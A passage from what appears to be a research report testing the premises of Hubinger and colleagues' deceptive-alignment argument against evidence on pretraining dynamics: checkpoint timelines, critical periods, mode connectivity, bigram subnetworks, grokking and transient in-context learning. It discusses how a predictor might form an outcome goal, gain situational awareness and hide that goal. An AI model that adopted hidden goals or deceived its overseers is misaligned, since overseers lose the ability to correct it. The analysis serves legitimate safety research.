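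Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 short tasks to checkpoints from four families of models, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, extracting a fact from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge, such as the capital of a country, came later, followed by arithmetic with several steps. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even when the models had trained on different text.

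The result depends on the definition of learning. The order of learning was consistent when a task counted as learned once accuracy passed a fixed level, but much less so when the level was a fraction of each model's best score. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, or nearly 10,000 Pythia steps, so they don't show the order of anything that happened before the first one.

### The timeline

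| Capability | Model | Point in training | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs most like tables of single words and word pairs | Pythia, several sizes | Steps 64–256 (0.1–0.5 billion tokens) | Loss on text generated from counts | Belrose and colleagues |
| Loss depends on broad classes of words | Pythia-1B | Mostly steps 64–1,000 (0.1–2 billion tokens) | Loss gradient along the directions a probe reads | Wang and colleagues |
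| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-1B | 0.13–4 billion tokens | Choice between paired sentences | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Induction heads | Transformers with two or more layers | 2.5–5 billion tokens, varying with batch and sequence length | Attention on repeated random tokens | Olsson and colleagues |
| Most learned features begin to form | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | About step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | Crosscoders | Ge and colleagues |
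| Features for the wider context | Pythia-6.9B | Mostly steps 10,000–100,000 (20–200 billion tokens) | Crosscoders | Ge and colleagues |
| Facts about individuals | 44-million-parameter transformer, invented biographies | After a plateau that lengthens with the number of people | Loss on the words that state a fact | Zucchet and colleagues |
| Simple world knowledge | Four families, 410 million–13 billion parameters | After copying and simple string operations | Accuracy on short tasks | Liu and colleagues |
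| Representations of space, time or truth | None | No checkpoint measurement in these studies | Probes could test this | None |
| Other agents' aims, look-ahead, situational awareness | None | No checkpoint measurement in these studies | See below | None |

The gap in the second-to-last row matters for the prerequisite premise. Probes for space, time and truth would test whether activations encode a city's position, an event's date or a statement's truth. Such information is closer to a world model than anything Wang and colleagues' twelve probes read. A successful probe on a finished model would show that the information is present but not when it appeared, so researchers would need to run the same probes on many checkpoints.

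A predictor has only word statistics to go on briefly. By four billion tokens, Pythia-1B had learned most subject–verb agreement, and its loss had depended on broad classes of words for some time. Four billion tokens is 1.3% of a Pythia run but only 0.13% of the three trillion tokens used to train OLMo-1B, another open model that Bayazit and colleagues studied. If an objective has to form before any world model does, it must form in a very small share of training, and that share shrinks as developers train on more text.

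It is harder to say how much of a world model an outcome goal needs. Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. A task that needs two skills should appear no earlier than either skill, much as an outcome goal should not appear before a world model. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task came no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in three it came before both. A model may be able to use a skill before it can pass a test of that skill on its own, so a low score on a test of world knowledge doesn't rule out a world model good enough to support an outcome goal.

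### Representing an aim and having one

An outcome goal also requires a representation of a desired state and some way of choosing actions that lead to it. As with the manager's email, a predictor may acquire both just to model people. For example, a network reading records of chess games can better predict White's next move if it represents that White wants to give checkmate and works out which moves would help. One move later, it has to do the same for Black. If the players are beginners, it should predict their blunders.

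When predicting chess moves, a network that had the aim of White winning would tend to give White's best moves too much probability and Black's too little. A pure predictor uses each player's aim only to predict that player, so finding a representation of "White wants checkmate" in the activations doesn't show that the network has this aim. To test for that, researchers would have to vary the characters' aims and look for a criterion that keeps influencing the outputs in the same direction. This test could still miss a network that predicted accurately as a means to some other goal.

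Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction for powerful predictors. They imagine that a pure predictor would never take a drastic action to predict better, such as turning the world into a supercomputer, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. The exception matters for safety because, once people act on a model's outputs, a predicted agent's plan can do harm even if it serves no aim of the model's own. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, whom nobody should trust either. Fixing the network's objective early would not remove this risk, which is different from the risk of a predictor forming an outcome goal.

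None of the checkpoint studies in the table measures when a model begins to represent what people or characters want. Liu and colleagues' tasks cover retrieval, word forms, pronouns, logic and mathematics. In one passage, Nora gives apples to Ben, who gives one to Li. The model has to keep track of who has what, but not why anyone gave apples away.

### Computation that looks ahead

Pretraining leads a network to prepare for later tokens in a limited way. Through attention, the loss at the tenth token of a text also affects how the network learns to process the third. Suppose a change to the weights raises the loss at the third token by 0.01 and lowers the loss at the tenth by 0.05. Gradient descent keeps the change because the total loss falls, even though the third prediction gets slightly worse.

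Induction heads already depend on preparation of this kind. The record that "Plimsworth" follows "Mrs" is useful mainly if "Mrs" appears again, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. Similarly, the network that Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies looks up a person's facts at the last token of the name, before it has to predict the birthplace or the employer. They also found that the recall circuits speed up learning, because errors at the later words can then reach the name directly.

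This preparation differs from planning. The network can become better at predicting the tenth token, but under teacher forcing it can't make that token easier to predict by changing its prediction of the third. To pursue a goal about outcomes, the network would have to compare futures that depend on its own outputs, and pretraining never rewards it for making that comparison on its own behalf.

Computation about future tokens in a predictor therefore isn't evidence of long-term aims. The studies in the table don't measure how much of a network's computation serves only later tokens, or how this share changes across checkpoints.

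### Situational awareness before fine-tuning

Deceptive alignment also requires situational awareness, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to come late because it does little for next-token prediction. Jacob Pfau questioned this in a comment on the online version of their argument, saying he expects situational awareness to help more as developers clean and filter their training text more carefully. For instance, a network that knew developers had removed duplicate documents could reason that it was unlikely to see the same document again. Hubinger replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in training where a model acts directly in the world, and that its timing matters a lot for deceptive alignment.

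None of the studies above tests for situational awareness at successive checkpoints, so the timeline doesn't show when it appears. Their results on facts suggest that it would come after common knowledge, because statements about how developers train language models are much rarer on the web than statements about capital cities, and Zucchet and colleagues' model learned rare facts slowly. Pythia's training data also dates from 2020, when people had written far less about chatbots than they have now, so situational awareness might appear earlier in a predictor trained on current text than in a Pythia model.

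A test would also have to separate knowledge about language models from a model's knowledge that it is one. A pretrained model that says it is a language model may only be predicting a chatbot transcript, and one that says it is a nurse from Leeds may be predicting a person's words while still representing its own situation accurately. Humans wrote most of the text in a typical corpus, so a predictor that always wrote as a language model would have a high loss.

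Better evidence would come from tasks in which a network could lower its loss only by using facts about its own training, such as how its developers filtered the text. Even then, the network might succeed by learning a pattern in the data without understanding where the data came from. To test for this, researchers could describe a new filtering rule in some of the training documents and check whether the network's predictions on other documents changed to match it.

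## Early learning that leaves lasting effects

An objective that formed when a model knew little beyond word statistics would have to last through almost all of pretraining. The persistence premise is that it would. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other lasting features, such as skills, circuits and weaknesses, and an objective might not behave the same way.

### Eight claims about path dependence

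*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* divides path dependence into eight claims and turns each into a question that experiments could answer.

| Claim | Question |
|---|---|
| A | How much do finished models differ when only the seed changes? |
| B | How much do they differ when developers change small details of the training setup? |
| C | Do finished models fall into a few distinct groups, or do they vary continuously? |
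| D | Does a run join one group early and stay in it? |
| E | Does a half-trained model predict the properties of the finished one? |
| F | Does an intervention early in training change the finished model? |
| G | Do circuits from early in training survive to the end? |
| H | Can a fixed rule, such as "the smallest circuit wins", pick out the finished model without following training step by step? |

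The post suggests that the answers tend to go together, but it doesn't prove this or take a position on how path-dependent real training is. A reader commented that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not. That caution applies to much of the evidence below, which comes from image classifiers.

The persistence premise depends on E and G, applied to objectives instead of circuits, but not on whether runs differ from one another. If half of all runs formed a prediction goal, the other half formed a proxy goal about grammar, and every run kept its goal, no run would end with an outcome goal. Hubinger and colleagues' complexity argument does depend on something like a yes to H, because it ranks finished models by how much each has to specify.

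The post distinguishes two kinds of predictability, consistency between runs and consistency over time. If a hundred runs all aim at grammatical text at step 1,000 and all aim at accurate prediction at the end, any two runs agree at both points, but the early objective has not lasted in any of them. If instead sixty runs aim at prediction and forty at grammar at step 1,000, and none of them ever changes, two runs picked at random share an objective only about half the time, but the early objective has lasted in every run.

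The argument that a model's objective is fixed early requires each model to stay consistent over training, and agreement between seeds is not evidence of that. For example, Michaelov and colleagues report that models of different architectures and sizes go through the same n-gram phases, but each model's predictions keep shifting to longer n-grams during training.

### Ten seeds and two bad runs

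The PolyPythias runs with different seeds gave the most similar answers to science questions near step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this early peak is an artefact, because models that have learned little may all choose the same wrong answer.

They also trained probes for seven properties of language, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and measured how far the directions that the probes read turned between one checkpoint and the next, from 0° (no change) to 90° (entirely different directions). The directions turned most between about step 1,000 and step 10,000, and the turning then declined to about 20° by the end. The models' representations did settle, but the turning roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update and shrinks over most of the run. Smaller updates make a network look more stable even if nothing is holding its representations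 in place.

In two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size of 410 million parameters, loss spiked and accuracy dropped. To look for early signs of these failures, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint's weights with simple statistics, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. The two failed runs entered one state too soon and then skipped the next, long before their test scores fell.

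So the weights contained an early sign of the trouble. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to forecast final accuracy from a partial run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. This counts against E, but the other eight runs of that size finished with similar scores, so there was little variation to forecast. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, cites work that found fingerprints of the seed in finished language models. Such a fingerprint shows that some accident of early training lasts, but it may not affect what the model does.

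### Critical periods

A kitten can permanently lose vision in an eye that is covered early in its life, but covering the eye later has little effect. Biologists call this sensitive window a critical period and usually explain it by chemical changes, absent in neural networks, that make the brain less adaptable with age.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found critical periods in image classifiers. They blurred the training photographs early in training by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. Then they switched to clear photographs for 160 more epochs (passes through the training images), which was enough for the network to converge. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear images. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when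 it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of fastest learning, and little or none when it began late. The damage was greater in deeper networks. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate and with a different optimizer.

A network trained early on blurred photographs remained worse at recognising objects, apparently because it had learned that images contain no fine detail. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them, so misleading early training was worse than early training that taught the network nothing.

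Other early disturbances had no lasting effect. The network recovered fully after a period of training on upside-down photographs, and also after one with shuffled labels, where a picture of a cat might be labeled "ship". The shuffled labels are the closest thing in these experiments to an early change of objective, since training rewarded wrong answers that the network later unlearned easily. The analogy is loose, because the network probably had to change little more than its last layer to undo the shuffling. An objective spread across many layers might be harder to change.

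The damage from blurring may not be permanent either. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the original setup and almost closes the gap by raising the learning rate again once the blur ends. Developers don't normally raise it again in pretraining. The learning rate of a Pythia run rises briefly and then declines until the end, so early damage of this kind could well last in a predictor. But developers shuffle the text an ordinary predictor trains on, so the first batches are much like the last, and the predictor doesn't switch from defective data to good data.

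### How one pathway shuts out another

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse with equations like those of Saxe and colleagues. Their network has two separate pathways from input to output, like two eyes, and it adds up what the pathways produce. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strength of one pattern in each pathway, and let $s$ be its strength in the data. If each pathway has two layers and small, equal starting weights, their equations reduce to

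$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a-b), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = 2b\,(s-a-b)$$

Both strengths grow by the same percentage at any moment, so their ratio stays constant unless something interferes. With $s = 4$ and both starting at 0.001, each pathway ends with a strength of 2. If pathway B can't learn until A reaches a strength of 1, which takes about $0.9\tau$, A is by then a thousand times stronger than B. That ratio holds for the rest of training, which ends with A at 3.996 and B at 0.004. Blocking B for the same time after both have reached 2 has no effect, because the error is already zero and neither strength would have changed.

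The early block matters more when the pathways are deeper. With three layers per pathway, the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage than the weaker one. In the same example, B ends at about 0.001, barely above its starting value.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in simulated networks with four layers per pathway. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every pattern. Blocking B in the middle of training changed only the four weakest patterns, which the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect.

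In another simulation, B was blocked early and A could never learn one particular pattern. B then learned only that pattern, so the early block hadn't damaged its ability to learn. B stayed idle because A had already removed the error that B would have learned from.

The early block has a lasting effect on which pathway the network relies on, but the network as a whole computes the same function either way, so the loss is the same. An objective could last in the same way if it came to control the outputs early and left no error for a competing objective to correct. That condition is hard to meet a few hundred steps into pretraining, when a model that has learned only common words still has a very large error. Kleinman and colleagues also report that pretraining on one task can harm learning on the next when fragile features from the first explain the second task's data well enough. To interfere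 with later learning in this way, a proxy goal would have to fit hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text that well.

Early exposure can also leave lasting structure when no measurable skill remains, and that structure can help with later learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. The proposed explanation is that early structure becomes fixed because later learning comes to depend on it. This is a more promising way for an objective to persist, but only if the objective forms early enough, and is useful enough, for the rest of the network to rely on it.

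### Copies that stay in the same region

Researchers can also ask when chance stops affecting the result of a training run. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations to them. Then they examined the networks on the straight line between the two finished sets of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

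$$\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A network with one weight $w$ and a loss of $(w^2-1)^2$ shows why it is informative to measure the loss along the line between two trained copies. The network has two equally good solutions, at $-1$ and $1$, and the point halfway between them has a loss of 1. If one copy ends at $-1$ and the other at $1$, the loss rises and then falls along the line. If both end at $1$, there is no barrier between them.

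Frankle and colleagues tested 30 points on each line and counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than 2%. Of the networks they copied at the very start of training, only the smallest was stable. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. One of these became stable when copied after 1.5% of training and another after 3%, while two larger ones, trained on a much bigger set of photographs, became stable after 16% and 20%. Later copies had fewer steps in which to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained the copies of two networks for the full training time, regardless of when the copies were made, and got the same results.

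By this measure, a classifier's weights settle into one region early in training. That region contains many different networks, and they continue to learn inside it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the experiment and measures the curvature of the loss along the line between copies. Copies with no error barrier between them could still have a ridge of higher curvature between them, and these ridges persisted for copies made later in training. The region therefore keeps narrowing after the copies first qualify as connected under the error test.

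This is consistency in the weights over time. It would support the persistence premise if the region determined the objective, but nobody has shown that it does. A model with a prediction goal and a deceptive model with an outcome goal could make the same predictions, so a straight line with no rise in loss could connect them. Frankle and colleagues' test measures only error, so it would count two such models as the same solution. They tested only image classifiers, so we don't know when a large predictor reaches this point, or whether it does so before it has a world model.

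### A bigram circuit inside a finished model

The best evidence that early structure lasts in real language models comes from Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025). They looked for a small subset of a model's weights that could predict the next token from the current token alone, with all the other weights set to zero. To find one, they froze the weights and trained a mask to select which ones to keep, rewarding bigram predictions and penalising large subsets.

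Researchers found a small subset of weights that closely reproduces bigram predictions, which depend only on the previous token, in every model they tried, up to about a billion parameters. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of model size. In the finished Pythia-1B, a subset of 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers) had token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram table. The full model's losses correlated at only 0.632, so its predictions had moved well away from bigrams even though it still contained a nearly complete bigram predictor.

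Chang and Bergen then searched for the bigram subset in 16 checkpoints from Pythia-1B's training. The subset matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had most resembled a bigram table. The model therefore kept learning bigrams after its outputs had stopped resembling them. Bigram information later spread across more weights. A subset of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training, perhaps because later learning had reused some of those weights for subtler predictions.

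A search this flexible might find a bigram predictor almost anywhere. It can build a fair one even in an untrained network, especially with trained token representations added. Chang and Bergen therefore also removed the subset of weights from fully trained models, which then wrote incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers made almost no difference. The subset lies mostly in the first layer, where it helps turn a representation of the current token into one of the likely next token, a step the rest of the network depends on.

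This is good evidence for G, but it also weakens the persistence premise. The early-fixing argument requires an early objective to keep control of the model, and the bigram circuit survived without keeping control of the output. Early in pretraining, the complete model's predictions resembled a bigram table. By the end, the bigram circuit supplied an input that later circuits use and often override. An early objective stored in such a circuit might also survive as one component among many, and the finished model might have a different objective.

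### Harder to teach and easier to damage

Long pretraining might also fix a model's early character by making the model harder to change. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's three trillion tokens of pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were always better before this extra training, but afterwards the model with three trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, about level with a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. They saw no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model over the same amount of pretraining.

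Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. In experiments with small models, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained, and so did further training at the same learning rate. They also derived the effect in a two-layer linear network. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but if the weight matrices are $d$ wide and the noise has size $\gamma$, the noise acting on the new pattern raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that increase is $2\sigma$. Learning a pattern of strength 4 therefore lowers the loss by 16 and raises it by 8, a net improvement, while learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers it by 1 and raises it by 2. Networks learn strong patterns first, so extra pretraining eventually adds only patterns that increase the noisy network's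 loss.

An objective persists if later training fails to remove it. Springer and colleagues found that later training removed more of what the model had learned. This fragility is close to the opposite of what the persistence premise requires.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, also found a reduced ability to learn. Part of each transformer layer works like a store of vectors, which it combines in different proportions for each token. If $p_i$ is vector $i$'s average share, the layer's knowledge entropy is

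$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Knowledge entropy is 1.39 for four vectors with equal shares, and 0.17 if one vector has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. In the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models, it fell throughout pretraining, so the models came to rely on fewer vectors. Kim and colleagues then trained different checkpoints on biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things, and tested whether the models had learned the invented information. Later checkpoints learned less of it and also lost more of their earlier abilities. Checkpoints from about the middle of pretraining performed best overall.

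Kim and colleagues suspect that models relying on few vectors keep overwriting the same ones. When they boosted the least active half of the vectors in a finished model, the model learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy. Inactive vectors are therefore only part of the cause.

Later work suggests that much of this depends on how developers run pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to the falling learning rate, which leaves the model in a sharp region of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a pretraining method that avoids such regions makes models more robust to later training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*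 (2026) finds that larger models keep their ability to learn for longer but eventually lose it, and that each further increase in size delays this by less.

The main reason to doubt that this hardening preserves an early objective is that it happens late. OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning began to decline only after about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, more than 80% of the way through. In Kim and colleagues' tests, checkpoints from about a fifth of the way through still learned new facts readily and forgot little. A model is therefore still easy to teach long after it has moved beyond word statistics. If the later loss of adaptability fixes an objective, it will be whichever one the model has by then, when it also knows enough about the world to hold an outcome goal.

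## Early solutions that later training replaces

A model learns easily for most of pretraining, so later training has plenty of time to replace what it learned first. If better circuits regularly replace early ones, an objective built from the early circuits would probably be replaced too, and the premise that early objectives persist would fail. Researchers have studied this kind of replacement most closely in small networks that do arithmetic.

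### From memorised sums to a general method

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but few of the others, so it had memorised answers rather than learned to add. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

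The finished network turns each number into angles on a circle and adds the angles. It uses five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. The next number up scores about −2.0, because four of its five cosines are negative. This method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs the network has never seen. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, but fell when they kept only those five.

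The researchers could then measure how well each checkpoint did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. The second measure shows how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
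| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually changed how it produced its answers while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement came when the network discarded the memorised answers, after the general method was already in place.

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment*, Hubinger offered grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network ends up with the exact algorithm whatever happens during the long period before it generalizes. This is true of the function the network computes, but the random starting weights still influence which frequencies it uses.

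### Why the network drops the memorised answers

The training loss is close to zero long before the network generalises, so better predictions can't explain much of the change. The usual explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers add to the loss. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty, training minimises

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

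*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the effect with a model that has only two weights, $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1. The prediction error moves both by the same amount, so they quickly reach about 0 and 2, which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but makes 3 + 5 equal 10. After that, weight decay causes nearly all the change. It reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for weights of 0 and 2 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so the weights move towards 1 and 1, where the model adds correctly. The training loss stays almost the same during this second phase.

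Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply this idea to circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas the weight a general circuit needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, the squared weights of the general circuit add up to 400 and those of the memorising circuit to 0.2 per training sum. With 1,000 sums, the memorising circuit's total is 200, so weight decay favours it. With 3,800 sums its total is 760, so weight decay favours the general circuit. The totals are equal at 2,000 sums. Grokking also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorising one, or the model wouldn't memorise first.

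This account led Varma and colleagues to predict that grokking could be reversed. They took a network that had learned to add and continued training it on a small subset of the sums. Below a critical number of sums, the network returned to memorising, and its accuracy on the others fell almost to zero. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Near the critical number, a few runs ended with only partial accuracy on unseen sums, including one that reached 83%, apparently with a mixture of both circuits.

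A network's solution in these experiments thus depends on its current training data and on weight decay. The memorised answers formed first but did not last, and the general method that replaced them was not permanent either.

Later work disagrees about how much of this depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing, so grokking doesn't require weights to shrink. The general circuit may still have been more efficient in those networks, because efficiency compares circuits that give equally confident answers, and weights can grow because the answers become more confident. Varma and colleagues knew that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and suspected that gradient descent itself also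 favors efficient circuits, though more weakly.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that small weights matter mainly because each update changes them by a larger proportion. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) puts more emphasis on size itself. For a given architecture, task and strength of weight decay, its networks grokked at almost the same overall weight size each time.

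Replacement also fails in many runs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with 12,000 parameters learned addition on a ten-hour clock. Two of ten runs grokked without weight decay, and nine of ten did with a weight decay of 0.1. None did with 1.0, which was strong enough to prevent learning altogether. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating weights. Weight decay removes weights that don't affect the network's answers on the training data, but some update rules that don't follow the gradient of the loss can keep them in place. Under several of these rules, networks memorised the training sums but had not generalised after 15,000 epochs.

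All of these networks are tiny, and each has two clearly distinct solutions available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Language modelling, however, differs from these small tasks in two ways. A language model's loss never gets near zero, so gradient descent always has some prediction error to reduce. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, which makes a single abrupt swap less likely. In a language model, a new circuit would therefore usually replace an old one because it predicts better, as when the larger Pythia models moved away from short n-grams.

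### In-context learning that appears and fades

Training can also replace a general method with a more limited one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label the last character in a sequence of handwritten characters and their labels. Every sequence contained earlier examples of that character, and a character's label never changed, so the network could either copy the label from the context or store it in its weights.

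To find out whether the network was using the context or recalling labels from its weights, Singh and colleagues tested it on sequences that replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random each time. Only a network that used the context could do well. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling and the network slowly got better at recalling labels from its weights. The decline did not appear in an earlier study with the same set-up because its training stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Most of Singh and colleagues' runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

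This is roughly grokking in reverse, and regularization affects it in a similar way. With a moderate penalty on large weights, in-context learning lasted for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks, and recall from the weights faded instead. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuit efficiency explains this result too, because copying from the context is a general method. In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters to learn or when some were much more common than others. Natural language has both properties, which may explain why nobody had reported such fading in large language models. Singh and colleagues did not test any large language models, but they did find fading when they replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMA models.

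Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied how one strategy replaces the other in a two-layer version of the network. They found that the later strategy is a hybrid, which recalls the label the last character had in training but succeeds only if that label appears somewhere in the context. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has 25. If a test sequence instead gives X the label 25 and Y the label 24, a network that learns from context labels a new X as 25, while a network with the hybrid strategy labels it 24. The network mostly answered 25 early in training and 24 by the end. For a long period in between, both strategies were present.

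The two strategies share the second layer, whose attention heads copy a label from the context to the output. The first layer determines which label they copy. While the network learned from context, first-layer heads attended to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later they attended to the current token instead. When Singh and colleagues put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost exactly as before, except in the earliest checkpoints. The second layer therefore did the same job under both strategies.

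Sharing a layer also helped the early strategy, in-context learning, to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network learned very slowly from scratch but quickly when its initial second-layer weights came from a network that had settled on the hybrid strategy. The strategies also compete, because the first-layer heads cannot play both roles at once. If a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy first, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed both.

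Singh and colleagues summarise this in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

$$(E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha C$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of in-context learning and the hybrid strategy. Each falls from 1 to 0 as the network learns that strategy. $C$ measures how much the two strategies compete for the first layer, $\alpha$ is the strength of this competition, and $\mu$ is the final advantage of the hybrid strategy. With $\mu = 0.1$, a network that has learned only in-context learning has a loss of 0.1, and one that has learned only the hybrid strategy has a loss of 0. In-context learning appears first because it is faster to learn, but the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. If $\mu$ is 0, both strategies reach a loss of 0 and the faster one stays.

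They tested this by making in-context learning easier. The context now contained the exact image that the network had to label, instead of a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then lasted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. An early solution can therefore persist in these networks if no later one does better on the training data.

Something similar happens in language models, where some of Yin and Steinhardt's induction heads survived but took on a different job.

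### Suppressing an early grammatical structure

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) tested what happens when a network can't form an early structure. They trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT isn't a predictor in this report's sense, but it learns from real text, here books and Wikipedia.

Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps into BERT's training, during a steep drop in the loss, some of its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words. In "the dog chased a small cat", one head might link "small" to "cat" and another "chased" to "cat". Soon afterwards, the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. To control this attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded it. The table gives the results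 after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment of the grammatical heads | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

The brief suppression helped slightly, but its advantage was no longer significant after further training. Longer suppression did lasting harm. At around step 6,000, the suppressed networks began to improve by a different strategy, which seems to rely more on the meaning of distant words than on nearby grammar. When Chen and colleagues ended the suppression well before this point, the grammatical heads formed sooner than usual. When they ended it afterwards, the sudden rise never came. Models performed worst when the suppression ended while the other strategy was forming.

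The suppression results are evidence for both sides. After a brief suppression, the model caught up with an ordinary one, although its predictions still differed from those of ordinary models more than ordinary models' predictions differed from one another. After a long suppression, the model kept a strategy with a higher loss than the one it had missed, even though training had returned to normal. A better solution therefore doesn't always replace an earlier one, especially if the network has already built a competing solution. Suppression is also artificial, since developers don't usually change the loss in the middle of pretraining.

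### What replacement means for an objective

Developers normally use the same loss throughout pretraining, so when gradient descent replaces one circuit with another, it does so mainly because the new circuit predicts the next token better. A predictor could therefore end up with a prediction goal whatever its early aims were, even if none of them survived. Unlike the persistence premise, this explanation requires only the loss to stay the same, not the objective.

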